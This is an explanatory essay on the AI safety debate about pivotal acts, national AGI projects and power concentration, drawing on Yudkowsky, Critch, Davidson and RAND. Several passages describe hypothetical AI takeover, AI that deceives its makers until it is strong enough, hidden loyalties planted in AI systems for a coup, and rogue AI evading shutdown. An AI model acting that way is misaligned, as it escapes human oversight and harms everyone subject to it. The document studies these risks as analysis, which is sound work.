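# Pivotal acts, national AGI projects and the safety field's criticism of plans that centralize power

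## Why one safe AGI would not end the danger

Much of the technical work in AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of building an AI that reliably does what its designers or operators intend. Even if one laboratory solved this problem, others could still build AI without using the solution. If a careful team builds a very powerful AI that does as intended, a careless team may build one that doesn't a year later. Unless somebody can stop or contain the second AI, it can do all the harm that the first team avoided.

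To reduce the danger, some people in the field wanted the first careful team to use its AI for one decisive step that would stop everyone else. Others want a government to gather the leading developers into a single project. Critics, many of them just as worried about AI, reply that such plans give very few people enormous power. The dispute depends on a handful of terms, several of which are used loosely in the field.

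### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A single system that could draft a merger contract and debug a satellite's software as well as specialists do would be well on the way to AGI. Definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive tests that people take.

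People disagree about whether AGI already exists. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Tests don't settle the question either. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

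Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), traces part of the confusion to people conflating how general a system is with how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is far better than people at one thing, while the earliest large language models could attempt almost anything but did much of it badly. Superintelligence is both highly general and highly intelligent, far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. An AI that could plan better than any military general staff and invent more than any research institute would qualify.

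An aligned AI reliably pursues what its designers or operators intend. An unaligned AI told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might remove patients from it instead of finding them appointments. The extreme failure is an AI takeover, in which unaligned AI systems take control from humanity. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an AI with internet access that persuades an unwitting person to do laboratory work for it, and uses that work to build microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on such machines. A takeover could also happen if AI systems ran a country's factories, power grid and weapons, and then stopped taking instructions.

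Yudkowsky uses "AGI" to mean a system that could overpower everyone if it went wrong, which would have to be much more capable than a well-educated adult. As of 2026, several companies may already have built AGI by looser definitions, and the world has survived it. The problem of the second AGI concerns systems that meet Yudkowsky's definition.

### The second AGI

*AGI Ruin* contains the best-known statement of the problem. AI chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build a system of any given power. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the large developers held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

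An AI that is safe only because it can't do much would not end the danger. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but owning one does nothing to stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Someone would still have to deal with the unsafe AIs, whether with the safe one or by other means.

If each of *n* projects independently has a chance *p* of producing a lethal system, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With fourteen projects and a 5% risk in each, the chance is about 51%. If one of the fourteen is made perfectly safe, it drops to 49%. These numbers are only illustrative, and real projects are not independent, because teams copy one another's methods and so share mistakes and fixes. But one team's success lowers the total risk very little unless it also changes what the other thirteen do.

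There is decent evidence on how quickly followers catch up with today's leading AI systems, most of it about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its combined capability index was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag looks somewhat longer in cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives an estimate of four to seven months from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding of six to seven. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to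 the best closed systems to prepare before others have the same abilities without the safeguards. It also warns that releasing the weights of a dangerous model creates an irreversible risk.

These lags are much shorter than Yudkowsky's two years, which favors his argument, but they may be a poor guide to the period he has in mind. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, writes in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that once AI outdoes human experts at AI research, the leading project could improve its algorithms much faster and pull far ahead of its rivals. A long lead would give the first team more time before the second AGI appears, and more power over everyone else while the lead lasted.

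The problem also assumes that the second AGI could do terrible harm even with the first one there to defend against it. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few?* (2026), a debate on the forum LessWrong, the participant cousin_it doubts this, arguing that technology improves the world's defenses against engineered germs and computer worms along with the threats, so the power needed to threaten everyone keeps rising. Another commenter answers that this is a bet that the defender has the advantage against every weapon a small group could get, and that one exception would be enough to lose it. Cousin_it concedes that there may be exceptions, and hopes that stronger AIs elsewhere would think of them first.

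According to Eli Tyre, the danger is as bad as Yudkowsky thinks only if conflict between powerful AIs favors either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and the decisive weapons can be developed and used cheaply or in secret. Nobody can check these conditions for weapons that haven't been invented, so the strength of the case for drastic prevention depends largely on a guess about whether they hold.

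### Aligned to whom?

A second AGI could be dangerous even if it is aligned. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), alignment researcher Seth Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders. He thinks the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average, and that an AI that takes instructions also looks easier to build than one with good values of its own. He argues that if nobody then stops AGI from spreading, more and more people will command a system that can improve itself, until one of them tells it to hide, grow stronger and take over.

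Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players. All would do better if everyone held back, but whoever attacks first probably wins, so each has reason to fear waiting. He adds that the worst person is likely to move first, because decent people hesitate to order mass destruction. His scenario ends in disaster even though every AI in it is aligned, but he doesn't think that outcome is inevitable. Nuclear deterrence has held so far among nine states, and he thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AI could survive one another for a while, though not indefinitely.

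It can end that way because "aligned" has two common meanings, which *Do We Want Obedience Or Alignment* (2025) separates. In one, the AI follows people's instructions and never refuses or works around them. In the other, it has ethical principles and helps people only as far as those principles allow. If told to draw up a list of journalists to arrest, an obedient AI would do it, and an AI with decent values would decline. But somebody has to choose those values, so the second meaning still leaves open whose wishes count. *The Alignment Trap* (2024) puts the question as "controllable by whom, and aligned with whose values?" and observes that any sufficiently powerful government or company could use methods for controlling AI.

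Whether an AI is safe is therefore a separate question from whether its controllers are trustworthy, and the early debate was mostly about safety. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would settle for an AGI that carried out some huge, decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This standard covers only survival, so an AI could meet it and still leave one person in charge of everyone left alive.

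Progress on the first question can even make the second more pressing. Davidson points out that dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and other workers, who can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly. AI systems that did their jobs and obeyed one person would remove that check. *Extreme power concentration* (2026) makes the same point using the political science of coups, which treats a coup as a coordination problem. A plotter has to get many people to go along, and loyal AI agents make most of those people unnecessary. An AI that misread or resisted its orders would be of little use in such a plan, so making AI more obedient also reduces its controller's need for other people.

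The same post argues that some of this shift would happen even without a plot or a single leader in AI. If machines can do the work, workers lose their bargaining power, and influence passes to whoever owns the machines. Rose Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile* (2025), which introduces an article for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, uses "extreme power concentration" for any case in which AI lets a small group gain vast unchecked power over everyone else.

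In a human power grab, a person or small group deliberately uses AI that obeys them to take control illegitimately. Davidson illustrates this with a short piece of fiction. In 2030 the US government merges advanced AI development into a Project Prometheus and puts Dr. Nathan Reeves in charge. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system, including those the military buys. No outside body can detect this loyalty, because the project's abilities have surpassed everyone else's. When the President moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Every AI in the story works as Reeves, its controller, intends.

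Davidson compares AI-enabled coups to AI takeover. In both, humanity builds superhuman AI and the AI seizes power. In a takeover the AI is misaligned and acts for itself, while in a coup it acts for the small group that controls it. Some precautions help against both, such as audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring of AI systems, and security that keeps insiders from tampering with training.

The reach of a power grab depends on the size of the lead behind it. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 was a great advantage but fell well short of that. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that a project with a decisive advantage might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm every other military power without bloodshed.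 This would probably require a fast, long intelligence explosion (AI speeding up the building of better AI) that could run without outside suppliers. Forethought calls this picture speculative and names some obstacles, such as a company's own government taking control of it, or other states threatening war or withholding parts that chipmaking requires.

If an aligned AGI had a decisive strategic advantage, its controllers could eliminate the danger from a second AGI by stopping every other project, but they could also do almost anything else they wanted.

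### Four kinds of answer

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI held that the first team with an aligned AGI should carry out a pivotal act, a decisive step that usually involves stopping others from building an unaligned AGI. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued against founding a team that plans to forcibly shut down the rest. He wanted many institutions to achieve the same result together, with each doing a part. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, is the best-known advocate of a government-led American project, while Forethought leans toward a coalition of democracies if the first AGI project is likely to become a world government in practice. Others want states to agree to slow or halt the most dangerous development everywhere until somebody knows how to do it safely. MIRI has since adopted this position.

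The four positions overlap despite their labels. Herd hopes that the first people to control an AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with their AGI using as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely enough to bring other governments along. This plan is both a slowdown and a pivotal act, and the world would have to rely on whoever controls that AGI until the moratorium ends. Any plan that works must be able to stop a determined developer, and proponents of the four positions disagree about whether the power needed to prevent a catastrophe in this way would itself cause one.

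## The case for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a website where he wrote background reading for alignment researchers. The current version of Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Hardly any action meets that standard. Ending a war, for example, would help many people, but it would matter in a billion years only if it changed whether humanity survived or what kind of future it got. In practice, researchers use the term for an action that secures a good future for humanity or makes one far more likely.

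### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky kept the definition narrow because he expected people to be tempted to stretch it. He calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that they shouldn't. For example, an applicant for an AI safety grant might want to write about truck drivers losing their jobs to self-driving vehicles, because that paper is easy to finish. The applicant could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile to one another, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but the paper would barely change humanity's chances with AGI, because trucking is only one of many influences on world growth.

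A tightly sealed AI that produced only machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance would fail the test for the same reason. It might advance mathematics, which helps alignment research, but nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world. Yudkowsky's list of things that are not pivotal includes curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market, and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and the proof did nothing to prevent anyone from building an unaligned AGI.

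The acts that do qualify are stranger. One is enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive today. Another is using a limited AGI to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. Yudkowsky considers a world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technology a borderline case.

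Until late 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters, such as an AI destroying the world. Destroying the world looks much easier than saving it, so anyone who asked how difficult pivotal acts are could get two opposite answers. In November 2021 Yudkowsky agreed to a rewrite of the page, and "pivotal act" now refers only to good events, while "existential catastrophe" covers the bad ones.

The term spread quickly after that, mostly without its definition. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complains that people on LessWrong picked it up from context and use it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter points out that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if another project is sure to succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI. Another commenter objects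 to the idea of a guarded term, and guesses that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage Arbital describes were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office.

Yudkowsky uses a deck of cards to explain the difference between pivotal and merely useful acts. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal, and the many other cards are lesser AIs, such as chess programs and voice assistants. Humanity keeps dealing until it draws an ace or a card that stops the game. Another voice assistant isn't pivotal, because the aces are still in the deck, and neither is a card that slows the dealing by 1%. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the game goes on. Yudkowsky considers a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% highly desirable but not pivotal.

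Excluding that last card is debatable. Eighty improvements of one percentage point each would do as much as the card that takes the red aces from 10% to 90%, but none of them would be pivotal. Yudkowsky grants that the distinction would be unnecessary if researchers could put solid numbers on what each project contributes. They can't, and he worries that without a strict standard they will drift toward comfortable work, which they can always argue helps a little. The standard is a reasonable rule for choosing research projects, but it doesn't show that small improvements can't add up.

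His best worked example is a set of uploads, human minds running as software. Suppose an AI can build machines at the molecular scale, and its operators ask it for a device that scans brains and runs them at high speed. They upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, so each one gets about 27 years of thought per calendar day. If the nearest rival project is six months behind, each researcher has about 5,000 years before it catches up.

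The uploads might still fail to solve alignment, so creating them would not by itself save the world or doom it. Yudkowsky counts creating them as pivotal because the same fifty people would otherwise be racing the rest of the world at equal speed, with little time to check their work. The example slightly overstates the uploads' advantage, because only their thinking speeds up. An experiment that takes an ordinary computer an hour would feel to them like almost fourteen months, so they could develop theory much more easily than test it.

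### From a sovereign AI to a task AGI

It is easy to make an AI that is perfectly safe but useless for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The hard part is finding an act that would be enough, and that an AI could perform without being good at many other things. A task AGI is a powerful AI built to carry out such limited jobs for its operators. The alternative is a sovereign AI, which acts on its own judgment to shape the long-term future.

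In its early years, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, MIRI hoped to build a sovereign itself, in the form of a "Friendly AI". According to an old description quoted in the LessWrong post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or "a functional equivalent", creating one. The leading proposal for the AI's goal was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly whatever humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. During the 2010s MIRI came to favor building a task AGI first and leaving the sovereign for later.

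A commenter on one of MIRI's strategy posts complained that the institute had never explained this change. Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the fullest explanation years later, in comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). Bensinger expects humanity to build something like CEV eventually, but he thinks that getting it right will take decades of experience with working AGI and that other developers won't wait that long. A task AGI could stop them, giving everyone the option of waiting. The standard example of a limited task is to place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate. An AI would need extraordinary technology to do this, but only a small part of human values, enough to produce the strawberries without wrecking anything important.

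Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubted that the small task was easier. She argued that what a given agent wants is a natural concept and may have a fairly short mathematical description, while "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is not natural at all, because the meaning of "undesirable" depends on nearly everything people care about. Yudkowsky answered that CEV would be unnecessary if humans had a known utility function, a single consistent ranking of outcomes, but they don't. Developers would have to use data gathered while the AI was still weak to work out what people want in situations that nobody has faced, and a strong AI could fool or physically take apart the people who rate its answers. He considers CEV far harder to train into a dangerously intelligent system than corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction.

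Bensinger conceded part of Kosoy's point, writing that a task AGI may not be strictly easier. But he can't see anyone getting CEV to work in the first AGI within a year or two of learning how to build one, and he thinks people could realistically manage a limited task in that time. He also thinks a sovereign that is 95% right could produce far worse outcomes than a task AGI that is 95% right. So the preference for task AGI depends more on the deadline than on any proof that limited tasks are simple, and a longer deadline would weaken it.

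### The 2017 chain

In its December appeal for donations, MIRI (2017) described how it thought things might go well. It worked backward from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely have to come first. The acute risk period in the third step is the time when someone could destroy the world by building unaligned AGI.

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about.
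2. To do this it needs a stable period in which to learn enough. People who fix the future in a hurry are likely to make catastrophic mistakes.
3. The stable period can begin only once the acute risk period is over.
4. Ending the acute risk period will take some new technology.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology in time is to have task AGIs carry out a small set of concrete jobs in science and engineering.
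6. Somebody must therefore build a "minimal aligned AGI".
7. The builder must be a trustworthy project with a lead over its rivals, and must understand in detail how its system solves problems.
8. Leading researchers must therefore steer early toward kinds of AI that people can understand and align.

The pivotal act comes at steps 3 to 5. MIRI aimed its research at step 8 because it expected that aligning most kinds of AGI after the fact would delay developers by several years.

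Some readers misunderstood the sixth step. Bensinger explains in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that "minimal" describes the AI's abilities, not the effort that goes into making it safe. Developers should work as hard as they can on safety and leave out every ability the job doesn't require, since each extra ability has to be aligned and adds another way for something to go wrong. A good design should fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than its builders intended.

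Others read the eight steps as MIRI's own plan. Bensinger replied that they describe what MIRI would be least surprised to see if the world reached a good outcome, and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. The most likely route to a good outcome can still be unlikely, and MIRI gave no probabilities for the steps. It also noted that other routes deserved some of the world's resources.

The seventh step matters most politically because it determines who would hold the AGI. MIRI called a suitable project "operationally adequate", or "strategically adequate" in some copies of the text. Such a project would need strong security, secret research, a heavy priority on alignment, enough money and computing power, a "trustworthy command" and "a commitment to the common good". MIRI didn't think any existing project met all these conditions.

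Bensinger later explained the two vaguest requirements. Under a trustworthy command, everyone in charge understands how hard and dangerous alignment is, and managers without technical training can't interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. A commitment to the common good means caring about people alive today and about the far future, and having enough moral humility not to put every attractive idea into practice at once. These conditions would protect a careful technical team from reckless bosses, but they do little to protect outsiders if the team itself becomes reckless or greedy, because they give no one outside the project the power to stop it.

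### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky defended the middle steps of this argument in *AGI Ruin*. He first claims that AI will not level off near human ability. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, surpassed all human knowledge of the game after about a day of playing against itself. Yudkowsky expects AGI to surpass people in science and engineering in the same way, and to learn from less evidence than they need.

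A system far enough above human ability could kill everyone if it went wrong, so its builders have to get alignment right on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. They can learn a lot from weaker systems, but some problems may appear only when an AI is strong enough for them to be fatal. For example, tests on an AI that can't yet deceive its makers won't show how it will behave once it can. Yudkowsky believes people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, because they could make mistakes and correct them.

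The leading developers won't get a hundred years, because others are catching up. Yudkowsky expects that for three months to two years, only a few groups will have AGI and could still choose not to push it to a lethal level. During that time, one of them has to use its AGI to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. The argument so far shows only that somebody must perform this pivotal act. It doesn't yet establish how powerful the AI must be.

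Many people have hoped for a weak pivotal act, something an AI could do while still too limited to be dangerous. Yudkowsky objects that if people could do the job without AGI, they could start today, and nobody has found such a job. If they can't, the AI has to do things its makers could not have worked out themselves, and weakness no longer makes such an AI safe. His example of a weak act is using GPT-4 to post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter about everything. This might improve public debate, but it would not stop a rival laboratory from building an unaligned AGI.

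Yudkowsky also does not expect developers to be able to give an AI only the abilities they want it to have. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because whatever method works for red cars will also work for blue ones. Similarly, the general skill in planning and engineering that a pivotal act requires would help an AI do things its operators never asked for. A safe AGI would have to be capable of killing everyone and reliably not do so. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents a meltdown.

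He usually illustrates the power required with the example "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train and run most AI). In this example, an AGI designs tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU in the world. The machines would have to melt new GPUs too, or developers could start again once factories had replaced the old ones.

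Yudkowsky says he would not actually have an AI shut down all the GPUs in the world. The machines doing it would have to find their targets in an immensely complicated world without harming anything else, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He treats the example as a slight overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would take, and uses it to test alignment proposals by asking whether they would work on an AI that could do this. Many fail immediately because the system they describe is too weak or because they offer no way to align a stronger one.

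Yudkowsky also meant his example, "burn all GPUs", to sound alarming. Every pivotal act he knows of is outside the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable to discuss. In a comment on Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he explains that he chose the example to be frank about how frightening such acts are, since vague plans always sound milder. If he named the act he has in mind, people would attack him for proposing it, whereas he can truthfully say that he doesn't intend to burn any GPUs. Because he hasn't named it, nobody else can check whether it would work or whether it is safer than the example.

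### Where the premises could fail

The plan needs a careful team with a long lead. MIRI wanted the lead to be large enough for the team to spend substantial time on safety. Epoch AI recently estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months. If leads stay that short, a team that took a year to check its AGI would find the same abilities available to everyone well before it finished. Davidson expects AI to speed up AI research, which would give the plan a better chance because the leader could then extend its lead. The team would also have to keep control of its AGI. Forethought warns that a government might take over a company with a decisive lead, and a team that had just destroyed other countries' computers could expect its own government to intervene very soon. To carry on, the team would need that government's support or the strength to resist it.

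A pivotal act also requires alignment to hold for a limited task, and some researchers are more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky. They imagine an AI that is superhuman at designing molecular machines but no better than people at hacking or manipulation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person and does little else, shows that such narrow skill is possible. But its developers could train it on a large collection of protein structures that biologists had already worked out. There are no working nanofactories to train on, and a million failed attempts at building one would be impractical. An AI would probably have to reason its way to the first working design, and the more general that reasoning is, the less likely the AI's abilities are to stay narrow.

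In 2022 Bensinger reported, in the discussion of *Six Dimensions*, that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then led MIRI's research, felt that their past alignment work had failed. They knew of no new direction promising enough to concentrate on. Some older projects continued, but too slowly to matter if AGI arrived soon. So by the time most people heard of pivotal acts, the idea's best-known advocates believed that nobody was on course to be able to perform one safely. *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect failure and presents the pivotal act as a requirement that humanity is unlikely to meet.

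The last premise is that persuasion won't be enough. If governments would agree to stop dangerous projects, nobody would have to use an AGI to stop them. Yudkowsky has answered people who hope for such an agreement by telling them to first win a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thinks this should be vastly easier to ban than AGI. He has a point that governments are slow to act on dangers that haven't yet killed anyone. But an AI that could visibly outthink every head of state might frighten them, which gain-of-function research has never done.

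*We should think about the pivotal act again* builds a proposal on that possibility. It criticizes plans such as destroying GPUs for suppressing humanity, and recommends a "gentle foom", in which an aligned superintelligence demonstrates how powerful it has become without harming anyone, explains the danger and switches itself off. People would then be free to choose regulation. The builders would still need to solve the same alignment problem, because they would have to trust the superintelligence to switch itself off, just as they would have to trust it to destroy only GPUs. They wouldn't have to force anyone, but the demonstration might also convince some governments that they need a superintelligence of their own. MIRI's leaders have since turned to more ordinary persuasion and now seek an international agreement.

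### Heroic acts and layered safety

In the discussion under Raemon's post, one commenter argued that people thinking about AI risk would do better to drop the term "pivotal act". He wrote that it draws a sharp line through a continuous range of actions and encourages people to think up heroic ones. In his view, engineers make complex systems such as nuclear power plants safe mostly by changing many parts and adding layers of defense, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next, rather than through heroism. He noted that a special forces team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, shooting everyone and shutting the reactor down properly, but that nobody would base a nuclear safety program on that.

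The commenter also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. He suspects that the idea replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. Imagining machines that destroy GPUs feels like progress because the story is concrete, but carrying out the plan might be harder than making many smaller efforts at once. He expects that as AI becomes more powerful, developers will want parts of alignment for their own reasons, since systems that do what they are meant to do also tend to be more useful. He doesn't claim that this incentive would be enough by itself.

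Bensinger replied that these objections are too general. Even if heroic acts rarely settle complicated problems, he argued, people can't use that rule of thumb to recognize an exception, and with AGI a single exception could be fatal. He thinks we can infer little from the lack of earlier pivotal acts because nothing like AGI has existed before. He also sees no smooth path from 2022 to a good future without somebody deliberately taking a major step. He suggested that plans made of many small improvements may look more hopeful only because nobody has written them out in enough detail to see where they fail.

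Bensinger's opponent replied that Bensinger had exaggerated his position. He accepted that heroic acts sometimes make an enormous difference, and claimed only that most safety comes from elsewhere. He also thought it much too strong to say that no gradual path to safety exists. It is more plausible that such a path exists but people won't follow it without effort. That effort could be spread over many actors and years, with no single event that anyone would recognize as decisive at the time.

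Raemon suggested that people who dislike the idea of a pivotal act should stop using the term rather than redefine it. But he also argued that any plan has to explain how the acute risk period ends, and that many helpful-sounding plans don't, even when added together. The commenter who had started the argument agreed that it is worth asking at what point a plan is supposed to reach safety, but rejected the assumption that small changes generally don't add up.

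The comparison with nuclear power only partly supports the case for layered safety. Reactors became safer partly because engineers could study accidents and correct their designs, but Yudkowsky argues that no one will get to study a fatal AGI. Safety layers also protect only the plant that has them, but regulators can inspect every plant in their country and shut down those that refuse to comply. Layered safety for AGI would need a similar way to inspect and stop every developer in the world, and building it would take far more than one team.

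## The case for many institutions acting instead of one

Andrew Critch accepts much of the argument for a pivotal act. He thinks AGI could kill everyone, that one safe project wouldn't stop another from building an unsafe AGI, and that humanity has to change course, but he objects to one team forcing that change on everyone else. The first of his two 2022 posts on this describes the damage a team does by planning to shut its rivals down. The second, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, describes how many institutions might reach the same result together.

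Critch uses "force" to mean methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. A team might hack into a rival's computers and delete its data, or send tiny robots to destroy its chips without directly hurting anyone. It might also use AI-written media campaigns to get the rival shut down legally, or show off one of these weapons and tell the rival to stop "or else". Critch had heard dozens of people argue for such plans. Some were half joking about melting every chip factory, but at least a dozen were serious. He was relieved that the leading companies didn't seem to agree with them.

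### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

Critch argues that the problems begin with hiring, years before the team has an AGI. The team needs people who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. These people will find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which will keep their distance in response. Distrust also grows inside the team as it expands, because its members no longer all know one another and some leave for other laboratories. A recruit who holds opinions that are ordinary outside the team starts to look like someone who might betray the plan.

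In the second post, Critch considers how a chief executive would see an employee who is willing to cross borders and destroy property for the greater good. The two may disagree about what the greater good is, so the executive has to wonder whether the employee will walk out with a thumb drive and try to use an AGI against the company.

If the team gets a powerful AI, its members will have spent years waiting to use it. Critch expects them to feel pressure to act before competitors can stop them or prepare a defense, which makes rash decisions more likely.

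Employees change jobs and talk, so competitors will probably hear of the plan and learn that this team is willing to invade their property. They may fear for their safety, because an attack on hardware could go wrong and injure people. They will also expect the winner to control the future and impose its own theory of how to make AI safe. All this gives them reasons to hurry and take more risks, so the plan could increase the carelessness it was meant to protect the world from.

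One commenter doubted that this matters much, because developers already have more than enough reasons to race. Another argued that a laboratory's initial attitude is irrelevant because an aligned AGI would talk its owners out of a forcible act if it was a bad idea and into it if it was a good one, and rivals could foresee this. But most of the harms Critch describes occur before the AGI exists. The argument also requires rivals to believe that the AGI would be aligned and that its owners would take its advice.

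A third commenter objected that Critch listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them to those of acting together. In his view, aiming to act alone makes success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after other players react. Critch replied that the commenter was still judging the act and ignoring the effects of the intention before the act takes place. Neither gave an estimate that anyone could check. Critch cites no historical cases and reasons from how people and organizations tend to behave, but the behavior he describes is familiar enough that supporters of a pivotal act should count it as a real harm. He doesn't show that this harm outweighs the benefit, and it wouldn't if a forcible act were the only way to survive.

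### The missing step

Critch breaks the case for a forcible shutdown into three statements:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other projects' hardware.

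He agrees with the first statement, and with the second except that he would write "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". If stopping the other projects is the world's job, the third statement follows only with the added premise that nobody except the first group can or will do it.

Critch sees no reason to accept this. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Companies would still contribute advice and infrastructure, but they wouldn't have to make every judgment themselves and then enforce it at the last minute.

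Supporters of a pivotal act defend the missing premise by pointing, as Yudkowsky does, to the failure to ban gain-of-function research. One commenter who made this argument against Critch added that there is far more money in AI than in gain-of-function research. He later conceded that he deserved to lose some credit for his prediction, since governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work over the following year, though they had not banned it. Another commenter thought governments might treat AI differently because an AI could overthrow the state, whereas engineered viruses mainly threaten individuals.

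Critch is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from the two statements he accepts. Whether the missing premise is true depends on how governments would respond to something they have never seen.

### Who should hold the off switch

Critch does want humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He suggests disabling electronics with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, which would do less collateral damage than bombs. But he doesn't want AGI developers planning to build these devices. Most countries want somebody to be able to ground an unsafe airline, but they don't give that power to a competing airline. An AGI developer may also be wrong about its own system, and asking a deceptive AGI to design an attack on other people's computers would create a second emergency.

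Yudkowsky replied that such emergency tools were obviously impossible in real life. He wrote that he would change how he talked about pivotal acts if Critch could get the world to build them.

The best study of such tools so far, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), is discouraging. Written for the research organization RAND, it examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space, so that their electromagnetic pulses burn out electronics below. Each detonation would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 of them. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the pulse inside to a tenth of its strength.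 Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet looks little better. Nine of the twelve organizations that run its root name servers, which help computers turn website names into numerical addresses, are headquartered in the United States, but a capable AI could bypass those servers by using the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer also considers specialized AI programs that would hunt down the rogue one, but judges them speculative and liable to escape control themselves. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, that acting alone at short notice is risky, and that countries should ideally plan together before a crisis.

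Critch imagines non-nuclear devices installed in advance, so these results don't refute his proposal. They support his view that emergency shutdown should be a joint effort, but give little reason to think it would work.

It would also be hard to know when to use the tools. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a "robot insurgency", participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they had to establish who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. If several countries controlled the off switch, each would have to be convinced, perhaps while the AI was still spreading.

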